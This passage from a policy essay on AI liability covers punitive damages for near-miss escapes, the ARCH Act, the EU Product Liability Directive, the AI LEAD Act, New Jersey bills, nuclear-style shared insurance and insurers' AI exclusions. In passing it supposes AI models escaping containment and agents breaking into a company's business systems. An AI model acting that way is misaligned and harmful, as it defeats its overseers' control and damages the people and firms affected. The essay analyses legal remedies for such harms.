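In the last section's example of 1,000 escapes, one caused a $20 billion disaster and the company could pay only $5 billion. The unpaid $15 billion, spread over the other 999 escapes, comes to about $15 million each. A company that paid this on top of the $2 million in ordinary damages would have a good reason to prevent such escapes, even if it never caused the disaster.

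The same method works for the model with a 0.1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. The developer can't pay $90 billion of the harm, which averages $90 million a year (0.1% of $90 billion). If there is a 1% chance of a near miss each year, punitive damages of about $9 billion per near miss would raise the developer's expected payments to the full $100 million a year.

But this restores the incentive only if the precaution prevents near misses as well as disasters. The table shows how much the developer would save by taking different precautions, ignoring the smaller damage that near misses themselves cause.

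| What the precaution halves | Society saves each year | Developer saves without punitive damages | Developer saves with punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters and near misses | $50 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| Disasters only | $50 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Near misses only | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | $45 million |

Better containment might reduce both small accidents and disasters. But a faster way to shut down a model that is already spreading might stop a small accident from becoming a disaster without preventing the small accident, so the developer would still see little benefit in paying for it. A filter that stopped clumsy criminals but not capable ones would save the developer a lot of money.

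To address this, Weil would impose the largest punitive damages for the kinds of near miss whose prevention would most reduce the risk of disaster. That helps with the last row of the table, but a precaution that doesn't affect near misses still won't reduce the developer's punitive damages.

The awards also have to be small enough for the company to pay. A $9 billion award would leave a developer that had $10 billion with only $1 billion to lose in a later disaster. If near misses were less than nine times as common as disasters, the award would have to exceed $10 billion, which is more than the developer could pay.

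Another problem is estimating how bad things could have been. Weil imagines a system that had one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million a life, the first risk comes to $1 billion (100 expected deaths) and the second to $80 billion (8,000 expected deaths, from a population of eight billion). If a jury put the chance of extinction at one in ten million, the $80 billion would become $8 billion. It's hard to see what evidence could show which estimate was right.

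Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. He argues that juries don't have to be accurate as long as they don't consistently err high or low, because a company decides how careful to be based on what it expects to pay. The economist Robin Hanson has instead proposed a fixed formula in which damages rise with the number of listed warning signs that are present. Weil thinks this formula would track the real risk less well and still leave juries a lot of discretion, since many of the signs aren't simply present or absent.

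Current law would also have to change. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be relative to compensation. The Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. A punitive award of $15 million on top of $2 million in compensation would probably be upheld, but one of $9 billion would require about $1 billion in compensation.

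The ARCH Act doesn't include Weil's remedy. It covers a near miss only if the accident was bad enough to meet one of the thresholds, so it would not apply to most of the cases in which a company could afford to pay.

### Whether liability discourages companies from looking for risks

Ramakrishnan's main objection, which applies to nearly any form of liability, is that it might discourage a selfish company from testing its product for dangers. Testing creates documents that might help victims prove that the product caused the harm, or that the company knew about the danger and carried on, which could lead to punitive damages.

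Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test. Ramakrishnan argues that the problem is worse for AI because hardly anyone outside the companies can study the most serious risks. He calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that good documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that such records could reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. This argument works under negligence, because the records can show that the company took reasonable care. Reasonable care isn't a defence under the ARCH Act, so the records would be much less useful to the company.

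Strict liability removes one reason for a company to stay ignorant of dangers. Victims wouldn't have to prove that the company knew about a danger, so it would gain less by keeping that knowledge out of its records. It would also have a reason to find and fix dangers, since it would have to pay for the harm whether or not it knew about them. Van der Merwe and colleagues list strict liability among the possible remedies for this reason, along with a legal duty to investigate risks.

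Ramakrishnan replies that this is at best a partial solution. Juries would still award more against a company that knowingly did something dangerous, and evidence that a model could cause a certain kind of harm would become more costly to the company. If a disaster would cost far more than the company could pay, most of the benefit of finding the danger would also go to other people.

To counteract this, Ramakrishnan suggests that a company could owe extra damages if it hadn't looked for a harm or disclosed it. After a catastrophe, executives could be personally liable if the company hadn't hired independent evaluators. These measures would probably help, but he doubts they would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, was the best way to regulate AI and that stricter rules might be premature. He now wants the law to make developers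 investigate their risks and let independent experts or officials check the work before anyone gets hurt. A safety-case regime would require much of this.

### Proof and delay

Strict liability would make lawsuits simpler. Under negligence, victims may have to show that a precaution the developer failed to take would have prevented the harm. Weil considers this a serious obstacle in AI cases, since it may be impossible to tell whether another month of testing would have revealed the problem.

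Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. Suppose a criminal shuts down a water supply with code that any of three open models could have written. If the criminal ran the model on a private computer, there may be no record of which model it was. A company that keeps its model on its own servers will often have logs that victims can demand. Ramakrishnan points out that this difference could reward companies for releasing their weights, which is the riskier choice. Negligence law weakens this incentive a little, because a jury might find the release itself careless.

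Ramakrishnan also argues that courts are often lenient about causation when a defendant has clearly behaved badly. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain didn't turn back for a missing sailor who had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The court made the shipowner pay in full, although nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor. Judges might be less lenient about causation if a case never examined the developer's behaviour, though Ramakrishnan admits this is speculative.

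Lawsuits are slow as well. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can come years or even decades after a claim, and that most claims settle without producing a ruling that other companies can learn from. The model involved would be long out of date by the time of a judgment. Delay matters less if companies can predict the result, which is easier under the ARCH Act than under negligence because they wouldn't have to wait for a court to decide what reasonable care means for AI.

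A more worrying problem is that liability deters a company only as much as the company believes its model is risky. The company that most underestimates the risk will expect to pay the least and will release its model first. Weil would require developers to carry insurance, so that a more cautious insurer has to agree with the developer's estimate of the risk.

### What it would do to open models

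The five-year rule is probably the most controversial part of the bill. A developer that releases weights can't see how people use them, withdraw them or install new safeguards on every copy. It also earns little directly from most of the people who benefit. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability in general makes a developer pay for all the harm from its model, even though it receives only part of the benefit. Open models let independent researchers study safety and help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems. Both groups lose those benefits if a developer can't afford the liability.

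Weil responds that governments should subsidise the benefits directly. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general subsidy wouldn't change a company's reasons for withholding a particular ability. If a model could write code that helped a thousand defenders and one attacker, a grant for AI research wouldn't make the developer less afraid of the attacker.

FLI could reasonably answer that giving up control is a choice, and that a developer shouldn't escape liability by making its model impossible to recall. The thresholds also mean that a developer wouldn't be strictly liable for ordinary misuse. That answer seems right for a model that could help cause a pandemic. It is less obviously right for hacking, because defenders and attackers often need the same abilities, and one more open model may make little difference if similar ones are already available.

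A state court might also struggle to collect from a foreign developer. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that open models from China would match the new hacking abilities of his company's models within a year and a half. If the ARCH Act led American developers to stop releasing weights while Chinese developers continued, the public would bear much of the same risk with less chance of compensation.

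### Ball's preference for contracts

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks Americans rely too much on tort law. In *How Should AI Liability Work*, he argues that fear of lawsuits holds back innovation and that courts tend to stretch liability rules well beyond their original limits. He would rather let companies and their customers divide the risks by contract. AI systems might negotiate the terms, and a florist would get more generous protection than a hospital because it uses AI in less dangerous ways. Developers that took part would get a shield against tort claims.

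He also describes two compromises that keep a narrower role for tort law. Developers could accept a central regulator in return for a safe harbour or a firm limit on liability. Alternatively, an industry body could set standards for reasonable care, and companies that met them would be protected.

A reader commented on the essay that the hardest cases involve people who never signed a contract. For example, someone whose hospital loses power in an AI attack has no contract with the developer. Ball's contracts could include compensation for such people, but neither side would have much reason to offer them a lot.

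Ball accepts that his system probably wouldn't cover catastrophes on its own. But he also thinks liability does little to prevent them, because the possible costs are so extreme that managers tend to ignore them. If he is right, the ARCH Act would change companies' behaviour even less than the judgment-proof problem suggests. His compromises deal with this better than his contracts, since a regulator or a technical standard can require precautions that managers would otherwise neglect.

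### Weil and Frazier on state liability laws

The ARCH Act is a bill for states, but Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, has argued against leaving AI liability to them. In 2025 he supported a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on many state AI laws. According to Weil, Frazier thinks different rules in each state would hold back innovation and be hardest on small developers. He also thinks AI is too new for courts to know what to expect of companies, and that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply liability consistently.

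Weil agrees that governments know little about managing AI risks, but thinks this makes liability more attractive. Legislators who disagree about the chance of a disaster will struggle to agree on safety rules, but they can make companies pay for the harm they cause without settling that question. A company that believes its model is safe should expect liability to cost it very little.

He also denies that strict liability would create a confusing patchwork. A company doesn't need different paperwork or safeguards for each state, since it can lower its exposure everywhere by making its models safer. The moratorium, by contrast, would have removed state rules without replacing them.

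Weil has the stronger argument about the ARCH Act. The act wouldn't affect most small developers, because few of them could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and it doesn't require judges to decide what careful AI development looks like. But he overstates how similar the states are. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that states have taken very different approaches to gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings, and legislatures could easily change FLI's thresholds or its five-year limit.

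One state's law could also cover harm outside that state. The bill applies if the harm affects a resident of the state or if anyone there could buy or use the model. If Ohio passed it, victims of a disaster in France could try to sue in Ohio over a chatbot available in both places. The Constitution would probably bar some of these claims, but a developer that sold its model nationwide would still have to plan around the strictest version that any large state adopted.

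## Product liability for AI: the EU directive and the US AI LEAD Act

Most cases of harm from AI will fall far short of the ARCH Act's thresholds. Someone harmed by following a chatbot's dangerous advice is more likely to turn to product liability law. Courts and lawmakers developed that law for products such as kettles and cars, and for years it was unclear whether it covered software. The European Union has now decided that it does. American courts are still deciding, and the AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would settle the question for them.

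### What Europe counts as a defect

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the EU's first Product Liability Directive, from 1985. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A manufacturer has to pay even if it was careful, but only if the product was defective, so the rule is milder than strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities.

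A product is defective if it is less safe than the public has a right to expect, or than the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses, its intended users, and whether it can learn after release. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour hurts someone. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice under the chat window saying that the chatbot makes mistakes wouldn't be enough.

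This test is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a kettle. Suppose a chatbot answers two million questions a year about medicine doses and gets one in 20,000 dangerously wrong, or 100 a year. It might still be more reliable than the relatives people would otherwise ask. A court would have to decide what error rate the public should expect, and there is no agreed figure.

The directive covers three kinds of harm:

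- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work;
- loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

Only human beings can claim compensation under the EU directive. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination aren't enough by themselves for a claim, though victims can still sue over them under other laws. Hugging Face couldn't have used the directive against OpenAI, because Hugging Face is a company and the agents got into its business systems.

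It is unclear whether the directive covers bad advice from a chatbot. According to its preamble, information is not a product, and the rules shouldn't apply to the content of things like e-books. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the court held that the error didn't make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information. The better view is probably that the company's software produced the answer, and the company could have designed it to produce a safer one, but no court appears to have decided this under the new directive.

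The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteers who wrote it. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large developer that gives away a model's weights, because the directive also treats some free products as commercial.

### Evidence, and what happens when proof is too hard

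The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. When the product is an AI system, this could be nearly impossible without the company's records, so the directive helps the victim in two ways.

The EU directive first gives victims access to evidence. Once a victim has made a plausible case, the court must order the company to hand over relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees the documents, and can require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. This is a significant change in countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure, as the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out. A victim might see, in confidence, a training-data record that would not appear in California's or the EU's public summaries.

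The directive also tells courts when to presume what the victim can't prove:

1. **The company doesn't hand over the evidence.** The court presumes that the product was defective.
2. **The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.** The court presumes a defect here too.
3. **The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.** The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes.
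4. **The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect.** The court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
5. **Proof is excessively difficult, even after disclosure, because the case is so complex.** The victim then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The fifth presumption matters most for AI. The victim doesn't have to explain how the system works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

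Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission to explain how the presumptions should work. The request is reasonable, since courts could interpret "excessive" and "likely" differently. Finland and Sweden have already proposed wording that might make the fifth presumption easier to use, according to Reed Smith.

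Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages testing applies here too, because a company that never tested its chatbot's medical answers has no test results to hand over. The fifth presumption reduces the advantage of not testing, since the victim may be able to win without test results.

A manufacturer has a defence if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the company knew. But the science of testing AI is young, so some faults may have been undiscoverable. Immature science could therefore help a developer under the directive, whereas it counts against the developer in a safety-case regime. Member states can limit this defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it altogether.

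A company is usually still liable for a defect that appeared after the sale if the defect came from the company's own updates or from its failure to provide a necessary security update. Contracts can't limit what the company owes the victim, and national laws can't cap it. Victims have three years to sue, starting when they should have known about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

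### When the directive takes effect

The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU has since corrected it. Member states still have until 9 December to pass their own laws.

Many member states will miss the deadline. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. At least four member states had therefore finished by early December, and possibly a few more.

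The delay matters to victims because a person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. In a country that is late, a court would have to apply the old national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible.

Chatbots already on the market stay under the 1985 rules until the company substantially modifies them. Replacing the model behind an app might well count, but only if it creates or increases a danger and changes the product in a way the company's first risk assessment didn't foresee. Companies will therefore have a reason to describe their upgrades as routine.

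### The AI Liability Directive that Europe withdrew

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that the product rules don't cover. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims, such as a job applicant's suit against an employer whose AI system had discriminated against her. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the defendant's fault had led to what the AI system did.

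The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, officially because it foresaw no agreement on it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Both explanations are plausible, since governments and industry disliked the proposal, which made it easy to drop.

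The break-ins of summer 2026 revived the argument. Risto Uuk of FLI told Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament thought the incidents had exposed gaps in the law. In a debate that October, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a liability law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swede, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and parts of it weren't yet in force.

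Kokalari's answer is a reasonable argument against more safety rules, but it does little for victims. The AI Act lets regulators fine a company, whereas a liability law would make the company compensate the people it hurt. Van Sparrentak has also found a gap in the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. That is roughly OpenAI's position on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

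### What American courts have decided

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long held that ideas aren't products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms and eating poisonous ones. The court treated the book's contents as ideas and expression, much as the EU's court later treated the horseradish column.

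Courts have disagreed about whether product liability applies to apps. In 2023, a federal judge in California allowed product liability claims over some features of social media apps, such as weak parental controls. The same year, a state judge in Los Angeles rejected product liability claims over similar apps but let negligence claims continue.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's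 output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

That ruling matters, but its importance is often overstated. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether the case could continue, and other courts don't have to follow the decision. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

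Florida's case against OpenAI is at an earlier stage. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and harmed children. It makes ten claims against OpenAI, nine of them also against its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Two of the ten are strict product liability claims, for defective design and failure to warn. As of early December, no ruling in the case appears to be public.

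In its complaint, Florida argues that ChatGPT's design is defective on three grounds: it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, its risks outweigh its benefits, and OpenAI could have reduced the danger with a reasonable alternative design. The third argument is weak. Florida suggests that OpenAI could have left out the harmful features and listened to its own safety researchers, but a court will want to know which features, what would have replaced them, and whether the replacement would have prevented the deaths.

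### What the AI LEAD Act would change

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (S.2937) in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim for AI, so that victims no longer had to persuade each court that software is a product. A summary by Durbin and Hawley, in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists four grounds on which a developer could be liable:

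- **Defective design.** The usual question is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.
- **Failure to warn.** The developer didn't tell people about a danger.
- **Breach of an express warranty.** The product didn't live up to a specific promise.
- **An unreasonably dangerous or defective product.** This resembles the strict liability claim in many states.

Deployers, meaning companies or people who use or operate the system, would face less risk of liability. A clinic running a chatbot would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the chatbot or deliberately misused it. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the clinic could have to pay in its place and then try to recover the money. This would help patients but burden small clinics, and it would give clinics a reason to avoid developers that might disappear.

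The US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and groups of victims could sue within four years of when the victim discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Contract terms that unreasonably limited liability would be unenforceable. States could pass stronger protections. Foreign developers would have to appoint someone in the United States to receive legal papers for them.

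The AI LEAD Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. That would help people who have already been harmed, but it can't change how carefully companies designed their past models, and companies would call it unfair.

The AI LEAD Act doesn't appear to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. If it lapses with this Congress in January, it will need a new Democratic sponsor, because Durbin is retiring.

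### New Jersey's stricter bill

New Jersey's A5607 would go further. It would give chatbot providers a duty to ensure that using their chatbots doesn't injure a user. Providers could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care in designing and distributing the chatbot (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*).

Strict product liability also applies, in principle, regardless of how careful the company was, but a victim usually has to prove a defect. In a design case, that often means arguing about what a reasonable company would have built, which is close to arguing about negligence. A5607, as Giella describes it, would mostly avoid that argument because the duty concerns the injury itself. It also covers general-purpose and customer-service chatbots, and applies to businesses that offer someone else's chatbot as well as those that develop their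 own. A small shop might therefore be liable for a chatbot it couldn't inspect or change.

Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine AI platforms $20,000 for each violation but excuse those that had made reasonable efforts. A company could therefore benefit from safety work even if that work failed. A5607 has no such defence, so safety work would help a company only if it prevented injuries.

The duty protects users, so someone attacked by a chatbot's user might have to rely on other law. An Assembly committee approved A5607 on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention. In mid-November the bill was before a second committee and still had to pass both chambers.

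### One wrong dose under both laws

Suppose a company sells a health chatbot called Sorrel, trained partly on posts from PatientTalk, the imaginary patient forum. In March 2027, Sorrel tells Ana, a teacher, to take three times the safe dose of a painkiller. She does so for ten days and suffers lasting liver damage, which costs her €80,000 in care and lost pay.

In Germany, Ana shows the court her saved conversation and her medical records, which makes her claim plausible. The court orders the company to disclose its tests of Sorrel's dosage answers and its training data records. If the company refuses, the court presumes that Sorrel was defective. If it complies but the documents don't explain the answer, Ana can argue that the case is too complex for ordinary proof and that a defect is likely. Liver damage is a typical result of this kind of overdose, so the causal link should be easy to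 establish.

The company would argue that Sorrel's answer was information, not a product. It might also say that Ana should have read the leaflet in the packet, which could reduce her compensation. It would struggle to claim that nobody could have discovered the fault, because asking Sorrel a few questions about common painkillers would probably have revealed it.

If Ana lived in Ohio, the AI LEAD Act would let her sue in federal court, where she could demand much the same documents under the ordinary rules for American lawsuits. She might argue that Sorrel should have checked each dose against an official drug database before answering. She would need an expert to show that such a check was practical and would have caught the mistake. Durbin and Hawley's summary doesn't mention any presumption for complex cases, so she would have to prove more than in Germany. If the company had advertised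 Sorrel's doses as "pharmacist-checked", she could also sue over that promise.

The documents that other AI rules require, or might require, could help either side.

| Document | How it could help Ana | How it could help the company |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | It contains a promise the company broke, such as to test health advice before each release | It is some evidence of reasonable care, which matters more in America than in Europe |
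| Training-data record | It shows that the company trained Sorrel on amateurs' posts about doses without filtering them | It shows that the company removed unsafe doses |
| Safety case | It gives a known error rate, or a safer design that the company rejected | It explains why the safer design would have failed or caused other harm |

The safety plans that SB 53 requires would be nearly useless to Ana because they only cover catastrophes. A public data summary like OpenAI's or xAI's wouldn't help much either. She would need the full record, which might show that the painkiller dose came from PatientTalk.

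A safety case would probably be the most informative of the three for both sides. If the company had considered a drug database and rejected it to save money, Ana could use the safety case as evidence of an alternative design. If the company had tested the database and found that it made Sorrel miss dangerous drug combinations, a jury might accept the decision to leave it out. A regulator's acceptance of the safety case wouldn't automatically protect the company in Europe, where compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

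Companies know that lawyers will read these documents. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and uses the company's warnings about human extinction as evidence that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous. Using warnings this way is worrying because it gives companies a reason to disclose less, as does California's use of OpenAI's incident reports.

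### Where product liability fits badly

Ana's case suits product liability because she knows what happened to her, what it cost and which company to sue. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that existing liability and insurance work best for harms like this, with identifiable victims and measurable losses. Assigning liability is harder when the companies are in different countries. Tran gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. The local firm may be clearly responsible, but the American company's liability is unsettled. The EU partly addresses this problem by letting victims sue an importer or a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative.

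Harm spread thinly over many people is much harder to prove. Suppose 5,000 of a chatbot's teenage users would have become depressed anyway, and its design causes 1,000 more cases. Each of the 6,000 has only a one-in-six chance of being someone the chatbot harmed. Even under the EU's fifth presumption, those odds would hardly make the chatbot a likely cause, so all 6,000 could lose even though the company harmed 1,000 of them. Individual victims with damning chat logs could do better. A state can also sue on the public's behalf, as Florida has done, but it needs good evidence about the whole population.

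The directive does not cover purely financial losses, even when they are widespread. If bad financial advice cost ten million people €20 each, they would lose €200 million in total but could not claim under the directive, and few would sue over €20 anyway.

If a criminal caused a catastrophe by using a model to shut down a hospital, an injured patient in Europe could sue the developer under the EU directive, and the criminal's part in the attack wouldn't reduce what the developer owed. But she would have to identify the model and show that it was defective. Showing that it was capable of helping with the attack wouldn't be enough. Software that finds security flaws is also useful to the hospital's defenders, so a court might decide that the model worked as the public should expect.

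Even if thousands of patients won, the developer might be unable to pay the damages. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to.

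## Insurance and shared liability: the nuclear precedent

Since 1957, American law has required nuclear plant owners to arrange in advance to pay for accidents. Several researchers want a similar requirement for frontier AI, because a developer that causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay the damages.

### How nuclear operators pay for accidents

In the early days of nuclear power, insurers wouldn't cover a reactor at a price that utilities could pay, and utilities didn't want to build reactors without cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which provides money for victims in two layers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts:

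1. **Private insurance.** The owner of each site buys $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site.
2. **Payments from the whole industry.** If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This layer comes to about $15 billion.

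If a court finds that the damage may exceed both layers of coverage, the owners can owe up to 5% more on the second layer. That brings the overall cap to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). If the damage exceeds that cap, Congress has to decide whether to provide more money, and the Act doesn't specify where it would come from.

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. The site's insurance pays the first $500 million, and reactor operators split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $1 billion even if all ten had run perfectly. The law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims might wait about four years for the last of the money.

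Victims have an easier case than under ordinary negligence law because the reactor's owner takes on all liability to the public and, after a severe release, must give up most of its legal defences.

The most expensive accident so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Insurers had money ready for evacuees by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and they eventually paid about $71 million. No accident has used up the first layer, so nobody knows how well the second would work.

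An insured operator still needs a licence, for which it must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that its reactor is safe enough to run. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it must also prove that it has insurance and show every year that it could pay its share of the second layer. If its cover is inadequate, the Commission can suspend or revoke its licence. A government that required AI developers to buy insurance but not to get a licence would be copying only part of the nuclear system.

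### Making AI companies pay for one another's disasters

The proposal closest to the second layer is in Friedman's Lawfare article *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025). If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman models this on state insurance guaranty associations. When an insurance company fails, the other insurers in the state help pay its customers' claims.

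Riskier AI companies would pay larger shares, whereas reactor owners all pay the same. A formula would estimate each company's risk from measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

Suppose there are three frontier developers, Linden, Rowan and Hazel. Linden has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster and can pay at most $40 billion. Under the formula, Rowan counts as twice as risky as Hazel, so Rowan owes two-thirds of the remaining $60 billion. The last column shows what each company would save if Linden adopted a safeguard that halved the chance of the disaster.

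| Company | Pays after the disaster | Expected cost each year | Saves each year if Linden's risk halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linden | $40 billion | $40 million | $20 million |
| Rowan | $40 billion | $40 million | $20 million |
| Hazel | $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million |

If the safeguard costs $35 million a year, Linden won't buy it to save $20 million. Under ordinary liability, Rowan and Hazel would have no financial reason to help. Under Friedman's scheme, they would save $30 million a year between them, so they would gain by contributing the remaining $15 million. They would also want to know what Linden was testing and whether it had fixed the cause of its last accident.

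Linden's own incentive doesn't change in this example, because it pays $40 billion with or without the scheme. The public gains extra safety only if Rowan and Hazel can influence Linden, which could be difficult. They have no right to inspect a rival's models, Hazel may wait for Rowan to pay, and Linden may put off obvious precautions in the hope that its rivals will fund them.

Friedman suggests that the companies could sign safety agreements, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, and hire outside auditors. They could also form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and offer more cover to members with better safeguards. Large American law firms already insure one another this way despite competing for clients.

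The nuclear industry is an encouraging but ambiguous precedent. After Three Mile Island, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still inspects their plants. Congress had introduced the shared payments four years earlier, in 1975, but they were initially capped at $5 million per reactor. The operators were probably more afraid that another accident would end the industry than of the payments.

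The bills in Friedman's scheme could be so large that a careful company might go bankrupt because of a rival's mistake. The nuclear limit of $158 million per reactor is meant to prevent this, but Friedman doesn't propose a comparable limit. And if Rowan couldn't pay $40 billion either, the victims would still not be fully compensated.

The scheme also depends on a court first holding Linden liable. If victims can't prove negligence, or can't prove which model caused the harm, the other companies owe nothing.

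### What insurers are doing about AI

Many ordinary business policies were written before generative AI became common, so insurers may have to pay for AI accidents without having priced the risk. They have started to exclude that risk. Verisk, which drafts standard insurance wording, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

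More than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, and regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. These figures come from CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank paper sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI. Insurers might not use the exclusions even after regulators approve them. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion.

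Some AI exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because someone accused it of using AI. Econofact points out that narrower exclusions can be hard to apply, since it may be impossible to prove whether a criminal used AI to write malicious software.

A few insurers sell policies made for AI, usually with conditions. Munich Re agrees on a target, such as an error rate, and pays if the system does worse. Beazley's underwriters ask how a customer manages its AI before offering cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) requires customers to meet its own safety standard for AI agents, with outside testing every three months. It covers up to $50 million per customer, and its rival Armilla covers up to $25 million.

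The conditions are promising, but the coverage limits are far too low for a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, which would pay for 0.3% of the damage in the example above. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Insurance had not fully paid for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

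Insurers are particularly afraid that one fault will hurt thousands of customers at once. They can afford to insure against house fires because most houses don't burn down in the same year. If 5,000 hospitals and banks use the same model, one defect could produce 5,000 claims in a week.

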